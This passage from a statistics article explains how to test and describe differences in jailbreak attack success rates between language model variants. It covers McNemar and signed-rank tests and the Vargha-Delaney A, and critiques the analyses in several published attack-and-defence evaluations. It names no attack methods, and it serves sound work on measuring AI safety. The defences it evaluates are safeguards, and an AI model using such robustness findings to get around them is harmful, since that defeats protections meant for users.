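The exact form's false-positive rate never exceeds the chosen threshold, but it is often far lower because only a few p-values are possible. With eight discordant items, a split of 8 to 0 gives p = 0.008 and a split of 7 to 1 gives p = 0.070, so a researcher using a threshold of 0.05 would reject a true null hypothesis only 0.8% of the time. This makes the test less powerful. The mid-p form is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction, which lowers the p-value for 7 to 1 to 0.039.

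Fagerland and colleagues calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The error rate of the mid-p form never exceeded 5%, while that of the chi-squared form slightly exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios. They recommend the mid-p form for any situation, and the chi-squared form for researchers who can accept an error rate that is often slightly above 5%. They advise against the exact and corrected forms because both need more pairs to detect the same difference.

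The error rates of the chi-squared and mid-p forms are averages over all possible numbers of discordant items, and the rate for a particular small number can be higher. If there are four discordant items and all favour one variant, the chi-squared form gives p = 0.046, although four coin tosses land the same way 12.5% of the time. The mid-p form has the same weakness to a lesser degree. With eight discordant items, a 7-to-1 split is significant under the mid-p form, although a split at least that uneven occurs by chance 7% of the time. The exact form is the safe choice when the 5% limit must hold in every case, for instance when a release decision depends on a handful of discordant items. However, it cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant items.

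The chi-squared form is reliable when there are more discordant items. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, a 2017 comparison of text classifiers, used mid-p for fewer than 20 discordant items and chi-squared for 20 or more. This rule is reasonable for robustness data too. It depends on the number of discordant items rather than the size of the test set, since a set of 1,000 items may contain only five discordant ones.

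The chi-squared and exact forms can disagree about significance even on large test sets. One of Kotawala's comparisons has 10,042 items and a gap of 0.46 percentage points, with p = 0.049 by chi-squared and 0.054 by the exact test. Such a result is borderline with either form, so here too the researcher should choose the form before seeing the results.

### How recent studies test pass-or-fail results

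Many safety studies report ASRs without any test. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) found that only 10% of 40 papers on language model safety used statistical methods to analyse the ASR more deeply, even counting descriptive measures such as precision and recall. In their own experiments, they had a judge model rate responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful) and compared the ratings with the Mann-Whitney test. Because the prompts came from one fixed set of 520, they could have used a paired test on the prompt-level differences.

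*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven language models on the same 250 prompts, with each model giving one response per prompt. Niloy and Rahaman applied the Mann-Whitney test to the pass-or-fail labels for all 21 pairs of models, without correcting for the number of tests, and found 14 pairs with p below 0.05. Their effect size was Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation.

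With only two possible values, the Mann-Whitney test is almost identical to the unpaired two-proportion test, and running the latter on the published ASRs also gives 14 significant pairs. (The knowledge base of GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, doubts the value of the Mann-Whitney test for categories coded as numbers and suggests a chi-squared test instead. For two categories the switch changes little, and it does not restore the pairing.)

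Ignoring the pairing probably misses some differences. For example, Gemma2-9B and Phi-4-14B have 65 and 50 successes out of 250, and the unpaired p-value is 0.11. McNemar's chi-squared test would give a p-value below 0.05 if the two models disagreed on 57 prompts or fewer. The published rates for the five categories of prompt imply about 62 disagreements if the two models' outcomes were independent within each category, which would give p = 0.056. Even a weak tendency for the same prompts to succeed against both models would make the difference significant. Checking for that tendency requires the prompt-level results.

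Cohen's d is also a poor fit for pass-or-fail data, because the standard deviation of zeros and ones depends on the rate itself. A 7.5-point drop in ASR gives d = 0.17 when it is from 30% to 22.5%, but d = 0.33 when it is from 9.5% to 2%. A reader who sees only d could think the second defence prevents twice as many successful attacks. The two ASRs and the counts of discordant items are easier to interpret.

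In one of these comparisons, the choice of judge affected the result more than the choice of test. A rule that searched for refusal phrases gave ASRs of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a difference that would be significant under any test. A language model acting as judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%, with p = 0.73. The rule recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 Llama-3.1-8B refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. McNemar's test would not have detected this error because it assumes the judge's labels are correct.

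Sometimes the two ASRs are enough to show whether the paired difference is significant. Niloy and Rahaman also tested defences on 20 prompts, again with the rule-based judge. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut the number of successful attacks against Mistral-7B from 10 to 2. If both remaining successes were among the original 10, the discordant items split 8 to 0 and the exact p-value is 0.008. If neither was, they split 10 to 2 and p is 0.039. The reduction is significant either way, although the judge's defects affect this result too. A defence that paraphrased the prompts raised the number of successes from 10 to 12, which is not a significant increase whatever the overlap.

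Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences for language models and used chi-squared tests to compare attack success rates with and without a defence. They disclosed that the tests were unpaired and that they did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so readers can work out how much these choices might matter.

For one defence, the successes against the model Phi-4 rose from 24 to 36 out of 100 prompts, and the audit reported the increase as not significant (p = 0.064). The paired chi-squared p-value could lie anywhere from 0.0005, if all 24 original successes recurred, to 0.12, if none did. It would be below 0.05 if at least 12 of the 24 recurred, compared with the nine or so to expect if the outcomes were unrelated. The audit may therefore have missed a harmful effect of this defence. (About 7% of the conversations with this defence across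 all six models ended in errors, and a paired test could use only the prompts that were completed both with and without it.)

Another defence raised Phi-4's successes from 24 to 38, with an unpaired p-value of about 0.03. This difference would probably remain significant in a paired test. The paired chi-squared p-value would exceed 0.05 only if five or fewer of the original 24 successes recurred, which would mean that prompts that had succeeded before were less likely than the others to succeed with the defence. Pratap and colleagues released their evaluation records, so other researchers can match the results prompt by prompt.

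### When an unpaired test is right

An unpaired test is correct when each variant is tested on different items. For example, researchers might divide 400 prompts at random into two sets of 200 and attack one variant with each set. If the ASRs were again 30% and 22.5%, the correct p-value would be 0.088. The division needs to be random because otherwise one set could be harder than the other.

Independent trials on a single item are also unpaired. On item 7 of the running example, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials against the base variant and 11 of 20 against the hardened one. Fisher's exact test, an unpaired test for small counts, gives p = 0.031. McNemar's test would require pairing the trials arbitrarily. Depending on the order of successes in the log, its exact p-value could be 0.016, 0.039 or 0.065.

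## What does the Vargha-Delaney A measure?

The Vargha-Delaney A measures how often the results in one group exceed those in another. If X is a random result from the first group and Y is a random result from the second, then

A = P(X > Y) + 0.5 · P(X = Y).

A ranges from 0, when every result in the second group is higher, to 1, when every result in the first group is higher. At 0.5, neither group comes out higher more often than the other. In the running example, A is 0.6875 with the base variant's eight item-level ASRs as the first group and the hardened variant's as the second. If we draw one ASR at random from each column, the base variant's will therefore be higher about 69% of the time. The two ASRs will usually belong to different items, because A doesn't use the pairing.

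### Origins

Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong introduced the forerunner of A in 1992 as the "common language" effect size (CL), the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another. Karl Wuensch of East Carolina University works through their example of heights in his teaching notes, *CL*. Men average 69.7 inches with a standard deviation of 2.8, and women average 64.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.6. If both distributions are bell curves, the height difference between a random man and a random woman has a mean of 5.4 inches and a standard deviation of √(2.8² + 2.6²) = 3.8 inches, so the man is taller 92% of the time. McGraw and Wong argued that people without statistical training would understand CL more easily than other effect sizes, but Wuensch reserves judgement because such people often have odd ideas about probability.

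The measure is older than the name "Vargha-Delaney A". Rahlfs and Zimmermann (2019), in *Effect size measures and their benchmark values for quantifying benefit or risk*, cite a version from 1966 and complain that statisticians have reinvented it under a "plethora of different names".

McGraw and Wong designed CL for normal distributions, then proposed an approximation for other continuous ones. Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, generalised CL to any variable that is at least ordinal, meaning its values have an order even if the gaps between them are not comparable. Harm ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so A applies to them directly. It also applies to ASRs from 20 trials, which often tie.

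The second term in the definition accounts for ties. Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, explain that if ties are impossible and P(X > Y) is 0.4, then P(Y > X) must be 0.6, so the second group is higher more often. If ties are possible, we can't tell from the 0.4 alone which group is higher more often, because the other 60% could be mostly ties.

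Robustness data can contain many ties. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of trials against one variant and 28% against another, and score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. If we draw one random trial against each variant, the first has the higher score 21.6% of the time, the second has the higher score 19.6% of the time, and they tie the remaining 58.8%. A includes half of the ties, so it is 0.216 + 0.294 = 0.51. The usual reading of A as "the chance that the first result is higher" is therefore exact only if there are no ties or if a coin toss decides them.

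### Counting pairs and adding ranks

To estimate A from data, the analyst makes the same pairwise comparisons as in the Mann-Whitney test. Each comparison scores one point if the result from the first group is higher and half a point if the results tie. If the groups have m and n results, the estimate of A is the total points divided by mn.

Ruscio and Gera (2013) give an example with ties in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*. The first group has the scores 2, 3 and 4, and the second has 1, 2 and 3. The 2 is higher than one score in the second group and ties with another, which gives 1.5 points. The 3 is higher than two scores and ties with one, which gives 2.5 points, and the 4 is higher than all three, which gives 3. The total is 7 points out of 9, so A is 0.78.

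Ranks give the same answer. The analyst puts all the results in one list, ranks them from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the first group. If that sum is R₁, then

A = [R₁ − m(m + 1)/2] / (mn).

A result's rank is the number of results below it in both groups, plus one for itself. The subtracted term removes the part that comes from the first group, leaving the number of times a result in the first group beats one in the second. The table shows both calculations for the running example.

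| Base successes (of 20) | Hardened results below it (of 8) | Rank among all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 13 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 14 |
| 18 | 8 | 15 |
| 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 44 | 80 |

Counting gives 44/64 = 0.6875. The rank formula gives (80 − 36)/64, which is the same. (The two base results of 4 tie with each other but not with any hardened result, so no half points arise.)

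### The same quantity under other names

The count of 44 is the Mann-Whitney statistic U, so an analyst who has already run the Mann-Whitney test can compute A as U/(mn).

Cliff's delta is the probability that the first result is higher minus the probability that the second is higher. It equals 2A − 1 and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no tendency either way. In the example it is (44 − 20)/64 = 0.375. Peres (2025) notes in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* that delta is also called the rank-biserial correlation for independent groups. The rank-biserial correlation for paired data is a different number, so a report should state which one it gives.

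The letter A refers to the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well a score separates two classes. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve, with the share of the hardened variant's results above the cut-off on the horizontal axis and the base variant's share on the vertical axis. In the running example, a cut-off between 9 and 10 successes gives shares of two of eight for the hardened variant and five of eight for the base variant. The area under the line through all the points is 0.6875. This area measures how well someone could tell the variants apart from a single ASR. At 0.5 the ASR doesn't help on average, and at 1 a suitable cut-off separates the variants perfectly.

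Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size*, shows that A, delta and the "probability of superiority" are all special cases or rescalings of an older statistic, Somers' D, when two groups are compared. Based on a rough count of Google Scholar hits, he finds that these measures are increasingly used but still much rarer than Cohen's d. He suggests free software may be one reason for the growth.

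### Which variant comes first

An A above 0.5 means the first group tends to have higher results. With ASRs, higher is worse, so the value of 0.6875 means the attack succeeds more often against the base variant. A would be 0.3125 if the hardened variant came first, or if the base variant came first but the analyst used the share of attacks each variant resisted. A report therefore needs to state the order of the variants and whether higher values are better or worse.

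Software can obscure the direction of the difference. As Metsämuuronen explains, U has two values, one for each order of the groups, and the traditional test uses the lower one. Here the two values are 44 and 20, and dividing the lower one by 64 gives 0.3125 whichever variant the analyst meant to put first. In Peres's example, with 10 people per group, U is 35 and A is therefore 0.35, which she subtracts from 1 to get 0.65 before interpreting it. Hamis and colleagues always report the value above 0.5 because they want to know only how far apart two groups are. In a robustness comparison, that practice would hide which variant is weaker.

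### Small, medium and large

Many papers describe an A of 0.56 as small, 0.64 as medium and 0.71 as large. Peres credits these thresholds to Vargha and Delaney, as do Hamis and colleagues. The thresholds correspond to the values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed for his effect size d.

The conversion assumes that both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ. If the means differ by dσ, the difference between two random results, X − Y, also follows a bell curve. Its mean is dσ and its standard deviation is σ√2, because the variances add. The probability that the difference is positive is therefore

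A = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This formula turns Cohen's three values into 0.556, 0.638 and 0.714. Rahlfs and Zimmermann list the same benchmarks as 0.444, 0.362 and 0.286 because they put the groups in the opposite order.

The running example has only eight results per variant, and they are far from normally distributed, but the formula is still close. It converts a Cohen's d of 0.74 to an A of 0.70, and the counted value is 0.69.

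Cohen intended his labels as rough guides. According to *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019), a d of 0.2 is about the difference in mean height between 15-year-old and 16-year-old girls. That comparison doesn't show how large a reduction in successful attacks is worth having. Hamis and colleagues report that Cohen warned researchers to choose thresholds that suit their field.

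Researchers also apply the thresholds inconsistently. Peres treats them as lower limits, so medium effects run from 0.64 to just under 0.71. Hamis and colleagues treat them as upper limits, so medium effects run from 0.56 to 0.64 and large ones from 0.64 to 0.71. The running example is medium by the first reading and large by the second. The derivation supports Peres, since Cohen's 0.8 is a typical large effect and not the biggest possible one. (Hamis and colleagues also call their bands levels of "statistical significance", but A does not show whether chance could explain a difference.)

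Cliff's delta has two competing sets of cut-offs. Converting the thresholds for A gives about 0.11, 0.28 and 0.43. The manual for a widely used R package by Torchiano (2020), *Efficient Effect Size Computation*, uses 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474, which it takes from a 2006 conference paper. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses them too. These numbers match a different quantity at the same three values of d: the share of the area covered by two bell curves that lies under only one of them. Under Torchiano's cut-offs, an effect needs an A of about 0.67 to count as medium and 0.74 to count as large. Peres's example, with an A of 0.65 and a delta of 0.30, is medium by her thresholds and small by Torchiano's. Authors who use such labels should therefore state both the cut-offs and the effect size itself.

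### Pass-or-fail results

When each result is a single pass or fail, A depends only on the two ASRs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the attack succeeds against the first and second variants. The first result is higher when the attack succeeds against the first variant and fails against the second, which has probability p₁(1 − p₂). The results tie when both attacks succeed or both fail. Therefore

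A = p₁(1 − p₂) + 0.5·[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₂)/2.

Cliff's delta therefore equals the difference between the ASRs, p₁ − p₂. Slides from ISCTM (2012), a society for clinical-trial methods, call delta the "success rate difference" when the outcome is success or failure.

For pass-or-fail data, A is the gap in percentage points on a different scale, so it adds no information. Unlike Cohen's d, though, it is the same for equal percentage-point falls in ASR from any starting rate.

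The identity also implies that the usual thresholds of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71 require the ASRs to differ by 12, 28 and 42 percentage points (11, 28 and 43 with the unrounded thresholds). A defence that cuts the ASR from 10% to zero stops every attack, but its A is 0.55, which is below the threshold for a small effect. A defence that cuts the ASR from 60% to 50% has the same A, although most attacks that succeeded before still succeed. A defence can have a large effect by this standard only if the base variant's ASR is at least 42%.

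If an older study has pass-or-fail results, its two published ASRs are enough to calculate A. Metsämuuronen repeats a common complaint that the calculation requires the study's raw data, but this is true only for graded results.

### Overlap and size

A depends on which of two results is higher, not on the size of the difference. Suppose five runs against one variant have ASRs of 51%, 52%, 53%, 54% and 55%, and five runs against another have 45%, 46%, 47%, 48% and 49%. Every result in the first group is higher than every result in the second, so A is 1, its maximum, even though the means differ by only 6 points. A would still be 1 if the second variant's ASRs were between 0% and 4%.

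The same thing can happen with less extreme values. In the running example, the base variant's four highest results are 13, 15, 18 and 20 successes, all above the hardened variant's maximum of 12. If all four had been 13, the gap between the overall ASRs would fall from 21.25 points to 12.5, but A would still be 0.6875.

Ruscio and Gera list insensitivity to outliers as an advantage of A. That is reasonable when an extreme value is a fluke or a measurement error, but in robustness data the extreme values may be the most important finding. Suppose the base variant has an ASR of 20% on half of the items and 100% on the other half, while the hardened variant has 30% on every item. Hardening halves the overall ASR from 60% to 30%, but A is exactly 0.5 because each variant is higher in half of the pairs. An A of 0.5 therefore does not mean that two variants have similar ASRs, or even similar averages.

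Cohen's d does take account of distance, but in standard deviations, which can also mislead. Peres points out that if people within each group differ very little, a "large" d of 0.8 could correspond to a difference in blood glucose of 0.2 mmol/L, which would be clinically negligible in many contexts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends giving the absolute effect in natural units first, such as "mean latency reduced by 70 ms", and standardised measures afterwards. For a robustness comparison, the natural units are usually percentage points of ASR.

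Because A ignores distance, it can also fail to put three or more variants in order. Suppose three variants have these ASRs on three items:

- Variant 1 has 20%, 40% and 90%.
- Variant 2 has 10%, 60% and 80%.
- Variant 3 has 30%, 50% and 70%.

Variant 1 has a higher ASR than variant 2 in five of their nine pairs, and the same is true of variant 2 against variant 3 and variant 3 against variant 1. A therefore ranks the variants in a circle, each slightly less robust than the next, although all three have an average ASR of 50%. Vargha and Delaney extended A to several groups by averaging the distances of the pairwise values from 0.5 and adding 0.5. That would give 0.56 here, but Ruscio and Gera say that such overall measures do not show which groups differ.

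### Trials, items or runs

The value of A also depends on what counts as one result. In the running example, the overall ASRs are 53.75% and 32.5%, so A over single trials is 0.5 + 0.2125/2 = 0.61. Over item-level ASRs, it is 0.69. If the observed ASRs are the true ones and the trials are independent, A over whole runs of eight items would be about 0.85. By Peres's thresholds, these three values from the same experiment are small, medium and large effects, respectively.

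The value rises because averaging removes noise. If a run consists of n independent trials, the variance of its ASR is p(1 − p)/n. For long runs, the normal approximation then gives

A ≈ Φ( (p₁ − p₂) / √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n} ).

As n grows, the denominator shrinks and the gap between the ASRs stays the same. With ASRs of 30% and 28%, the results are:

| One result is | A |
|---|---|
| A single trial | 0.51 |
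| A run of 50 trials | 0.59 |
| A run of 500 trials | 0.76 |
| A run of 5,000 trials | 0.99 |

This 2-point gap becomes a large effect once each run has just over 300 trials. If every run uses the same items and their ASRs differ widely, run scores vary less than the formula assumes, so A would be further from 0.5.

Metsämuuronen describes effect sizes as largely independent of the sample size, unlike p-values. This is true for A if sample size means the number of runs. Estimates from few runs can be very imprecise, and doing 100 runs instead of 10 makes the estimate more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it. Lengthening each run, however, pushes A towards 0 or 1 whenever the ASRs differ at all.

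In Ortin's comparison of Gemini and Qwen-Coder, the two models' run scores did not overlap, so A over runs is 1. Their mean success rates differed by 11 points, so A over single programs is only 0.55, just short of a small effect.

Both values are correct, but they measure different things. A over runs is the chance that one new run of each variant would put them in the same order, which helps in judging whether a single benchmark run is reliable. A over single trials compares one attack attempt on each variant, which is closer to what an attacker or a user would experience. In the software-testing studies that made A customary, the two comparisons often coincide, because someone who uses a randomised testing tool typically runs it once and takes the result, so a whole run is the natural unit. An attacker makes individual attempts, so an average over 5,000 attempts is not useful to them.

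## Does A still describe the difference when the results are paired?

A remains a valid description of paired results, but it measures something different from the signed-rank test. The test compares the two variants' results on each item, while A compares every result of one variant with every result of the other. In the running example, only eight of A's 64 comparisons are between results on the same item. The base variant has the higher ASR in seven of those eight and in 37 of the other 56. With 200 items, same-item comparisons would make up 0.5% of the total.

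### Three measures of the same difference

The running example gives three different values, depending on how the analyst uses the pairs.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44/64 | 0.69 | If we draw a random item for each variant separately, how often is the base variant's ASR higher? |
| Paired superiority | 7/8 | 0.875 | If we draw one random item, how often is the base variant's ASR higher on that item? |
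| Rank-biserial correlation | (35 − 1)/36 | 0.94 | How one-sided are the item-level differences when larger ones count for more? |

Paired superiority is Vargha and Delaney's version of A for correlated samples. Ruscio and Gera explain that it scores one point for each item on which the first result is higher and half a point for each tie, then divides the total by the number of items.

McGraw and Wong had already proposed a version for paired data that assumes a normal distribution. According to Wuensch, it divides the mean difference by a standard deviation that takes the correlation into account. In the running example, that gives 21.25/14.6 = 1.46, and 93% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.46. Counting directly gives 87.5%.

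Dave Kerby (2014) describes the rank-biserial correlation with a "simple difference formula", the proportion of favourable evidence minus the proportion of unfavourable evidence. For the signed-rank test, the evidence is the rank sums, here 35 and 1. The same formula gives Cliff's delta when the evidence is the pairwise comparisons from the Mann-Whitney test.

The rank-biserial correlation runs from −1 to 1, so 0.94 is not directly comparable with the other two values. On that scale, A becomes 0.375 and paired superiority becomes 0.75, so the three measures still differ widely even though they are computed from the same 16 numbers.

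A is the average of paired superiority over every possible way of matching the two columns of results. In the running example, paired superiority ranges from 0.5 to 0.875 depending on the matching. The actual matching gives the highest value because the same items tend to be easy to attack for both variants.

A formula shows how much this shared difficulty matters. Suppose the two variants' ASRs follow a joint bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution, with the same standard deviation, means that differ by d standard deviations, and correlation r. Then

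A = Φ(d/√2) and paired superiority = Φ(d/√[2(1 − r)]).

For d = 0.5, A is 0.64 whatever the correlation r. Paired superiority is also 0.64 if r is zero, but it rises to 0.69 at r = 0.5 and 0.87 at r = 0.9. A small, consistent improvement can therefore produce a high paired superiority even when A is modest.

*On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of a weight-loss drug in which patients who took the drug ended up one pound lighter on average than those who took a placebo. The chance that a random patient from the drug group weighed more than a random patient from the placebo group was 0.486. A 2016 article interpreted this as the proportion of patients who got worse on the drug. But if the drug took exactly one pound off everyone, it made nobody worse. The chance is close to 0.5 because people's weights differ by far more than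 one pound.

### When the measures point in opposite directions

Suppose an attack succeeds 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0 times against one variant on five items, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times against another. It succeeds more often against the first variant on four of the five items, so paired superiority is 0.8. But A is 12/25, or 0.48, which means that the second variant has a slight tendency towards higher counts. This is because A compares every count for the first variant with every count for the second. The first variant's 0 is lower in all five of its comparisons, which outweighs the tendency of its counts to be higher in the other 20.

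| Data | Mean difference | A | Paired superiority | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | +21.25 points | 0.69 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
| Running example, hardened column reversed | +21.25 points | 0.69 | 0.625 | 0.39 |
| Five-item example | −0.2 successes | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Five items are too few for a significant signed-rank result. But if 100 independent items followed the same pattern, with 20 items for each pair of results, A would still be 0.48 and the signed-rank p-value would be below 0.01. The test would indicate that the first variant is less robust, while A would suggest that it is very slightly more robust. A reader who saw only A and the p-value could easily get the direction of the significant result wrong.

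The two paired measures can also disagree. In the earlier case of 60 small gains and 40 large losses, paired superiority is 0.60 in favour of the first algorithm, but the rank-biserial correlation is (1,830 − 3,220)/5,050 = −0.28, which favours the second.

Statisticians have known about the conflict between A and paired superiority since at least 1992, when David Hand described it for medical treatments. Greenland and colleagues illustrate "Hand's paradox" with a control treatment that gives outcomes of 2, 4 and 6 and a new treatment that gives 1, 3 and 5, where higher is worse. Across all nine combinations, the new treatment has the higher outcome in three, so it appears better. What happens to individual patients depends on how the outcomes match up:

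- If every patient improves by one point, the new treatment harms nobody.
- If each patient's two outcomes are unrelated, it harms a third of patients.
- If the pairs are 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1, it harms two thirds of patients.

The paradox can occur even when each treatment's outcomes follow a bell curve. Greenland and colleagues report that, with equal standard deviations, it can occur whenever the means differ by less than 1.35 standard deviations. This corresponds to an A between 0.17 and 0.83, a range that Fay and other colleagues published in 2018. The limit comes from the overlap between the two curves. If one treatment's mean is d standard deviations lower, its outcome can still be higher for at most a share 2Φ(−d/2) of patients, which falls to one half at d = 1.35.

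This range shows only what is possible. If the paired outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two measures always agree in direction. A reversal requires a different distribution, such as one with many small differences in one direction and a few large ones in the other. A defence that blocks one kind of attack but slightly weakens the model elsewhere could produce that pattern.

In most medical trials, each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers cannot observe how many patients would have done better on the other. They can estimate A but can only put bounds on paired superiority. Robustness researchers, however, attack both variants on every item, so they can count how often each variant does better. If they publish the results by item, anyone else can too.

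### Which measure belongs with a signed-rank test?

One view is that A is still the right summary because it describes the two overall distributions. Dobler (2019), in *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses*, argues that the pooled probability is often the more natural choice for paired data. His example is a study in which each patient received a different treatment in each eye. Once doctors know which treatment is better, they will use it on both eyes, so patients will no longer receive a different treatment in each. He thinks the within-pair probability may be useful when the pairs are different people matched by characteristics such as age and sex.

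This argument applies only partly to robustness. Developers will usually deploy just one of the variants, so future prompts will go only to that one. But to choose between the variants, they need to know how each would handle the same prompts. Paired superiority compares the variants on the same prompts, whereas most of the comparisons in A are between results on different prompts.

A stronger argument for A is that it doesn't depend on the study's design. A study can estimate the same A by attacking both variants on the same items or by dividing the items between them, but it can estimate paired superiority only if it attacks both variants on the same items. Dobler also shows how to combine complete pairs with results that have no match. This could help when some attacks end in errors, although the estimate could still be biased if errors are more common on certain kinds of item.

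A also has an interpretation that uses the pairs. Greenland and colleagues explain that A − 0.5 is the average change in an individual's position within the combined distribution of outcomes. In the running example, we rank all 16 ASRs in one list and compare each item's two positions. Item 5 is in position 13 with the base variant and position 8 with the hardened one, a drop of five places. Across the eight items, hardening lowers the position by three places on average. Dividing by the 16 places gives 0.1875, which equals A − 0.5. In the five-item example, four small rises and one large fall average slightly below zero.

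Researchers who choose A can still use a paired test. Dobler describes randomly swapping the two results within each pair and recalculating the statistic to see how much it varies by chance. The running example has 256 possible combinations of swaps, and A is at least as far from 0.5 as the observed value in only four of them. The p-value is therefore 0.016, the same as for the signed-rank test in this example.

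The opposing view is that the effect size should match the test. Peres lists A's equivalent, Cliff's delta, under the Mann-Whitney test and the paired rank-biserial correlation under the signed-rank test. The documentation for *rank_biserial*, a function in the R package effectsize, makes the same distinction. The main advantage is that the rank-biserial correlation can never contradict the direction of the signed-rank test, because it is positive exactly when the positive rank sum is larger. Paired superiority can contradict that direction because it corresponds to the sign test.

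For most robustness comparisons on shared items, the case for a paired measure is stronger than the case for A. Paired superiority is easier to explain than the rank-biserial correlation, which can't be read simply as a share of items. An analyst who reports a signed-rank test could give both paired measures, and add A if readers need to compare the result with an unpaired study.

The same name can also refer to both a paired and an unpaired effect size. The effectsize function returns 0.94 for the running example if the user specifies paired data and 0.375 otherwise. The Cliff's delta of 0.50 in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that one model came out ahead in 75% of 144 pooled comparisons, which is the usual calculation, or that it won nine of the 12 pairs.

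Peres also lists an effect size called r for the signed-rank test, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Analysts usually calculate it by dividing the test's standard score by the square root of the number of items. Without zeros or ties, this equals the rank-biserial correlation multiplied by √[3(n + 1)/(4n + 2)]. The running example gives r = 0.84, but r would have been only 0.89 if all eight differences had been positive. For large n, the maximum falls to 0.87. An r of 0.84 is therefore close to the highest possible value, which readers may miss if they expect the scale to end at 1.

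### Ties in paired measures

Counting ties as half makes paired superiority 0.5 when the variants perform identically, but makes other values harder to interpret. A value of 0.75 could mean that hardening helped on 75% of items and hurt on 25%, or that it helped on half of the items and changed nothing on the rest. Greenland and colleagues warn that, with this adjustment, the value can no longer be interpreted as a proportion of individuals.

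The difficulty appears in an example from Ruscio and Gera, who compare how many promises 83 people made in their relationships with how many they kept. Paired superiority is 0.66, which they describe as a 66% chance that a random person kept fewer promises than they had made, "allowing partial credit for ties". People cannot keep more promises than they make, so everyone either kept fewer or tied. If x is the share who kept fewer, then x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.66, so x is 0.32, which means only about a third of the people kept fewer promises than they had made.

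The rank-biserial correlation has the opposite problem because it normally ignores ties between the variants. With the 992 zeros added to the running example earlier, the correlation would still be 0.94, while paired superiority would fall to 0.503. *Matched-pairs rank biserial correlation coefficient*, the manual page for another R function, in the rcompanion package, offers a choice of rules for zeros. Under Pratt's rule the correlation would be 0.75, which still gives little indication that the variants performed identically on 99% of items. As with the p-value, readers also need the number of ties.

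When each item has one pass-or-fail result, A and paired superiority are always equal. In the 200-item example, the hardened variant does better on 25 items, the base variant does better on 10, and they tie on 165. Paired superiority is (25 + 82.5)/200 = 0.5375. A is also 0.5375, which is 0.5 plus half of the 7.5-point gap in ASR. They are equal because each discordant item changes the gap in ASR by the same amount, however the other results are paired. The rank-biserial correlation uses only the discordant items, so it is (25 − 10)/35 = 0.43.

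Paired superiority also depends on the number of trials per item, because with more trials, ties become rarer and chance reverses the order of the variants less often. Suppose the true ASR is 50% for one variant and 45% for the other on every item. The expected paired superiority is about 0.62 with 20 trials per variant and item, but about 0.94 with 500, even though the true difference between the variants is the same. Values of paired superiority from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar numbers of trials.

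### Calculating A within each item

A third approach is to calculate A separately for each item, using only that item's trials. This preserves the pairing because it never compares results from different items. A signed-rank test on the item-level values of A can then show whether they tend to lie above or below 0.5.

For pass-or-fail trials, a signed-rank test of the per-item A values against 0.5 adds nothing to a signed-rank test on the ASRs. If the ASRs on an item are p₁ and p₂, that item's A is 0.5 + (p₁ − p₂)/2, which differs from 0.5 by half the difference in ASR. Halving every difference leaves the signs, ranks, ties and zeros unchanged, so both tests give the same p-value.

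In the running example, the item-level values are 0.55, 0.575, 0.475, 0.60, 0.625, 0.65, 0.675 and 0.70, and p is again 0.016. The mean of these values is 0.606, which equals the A for single trials from the whole experiment because both are 0.5 plus half of the overall gap in ASR.

The approach can give new information when trials have graded results, such as harm ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose five trials on one item give ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 for the base variant and five ratings of 2 for the hardened one. The base variant has the higher mean, 2.6 against 2, but A is 0.4 because the base variant's rating is lower in 15 of the 25 comparisons between trials. Which summary is better depends on whether occasional severe failures matter more than frequent mild ones.

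Averaging the item-level values can hide a large effect. Arcuri and Briand give the example of four values of 0.6 and one of 0.1, which average 0.5. If these came from pass-or-fail trials, the first variant's ASR would be 20 points higher on four items and 80 points lower on the fifth. The overall ASRs would be equal even though the ASRs differed on every item. The signed-rank test would not reveal this pattern either, with an exact p-value of 0.75. Publishing the five values, or plotting them when there are many items, would show the pattern.

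### Confidence intervals that keep the pairs together

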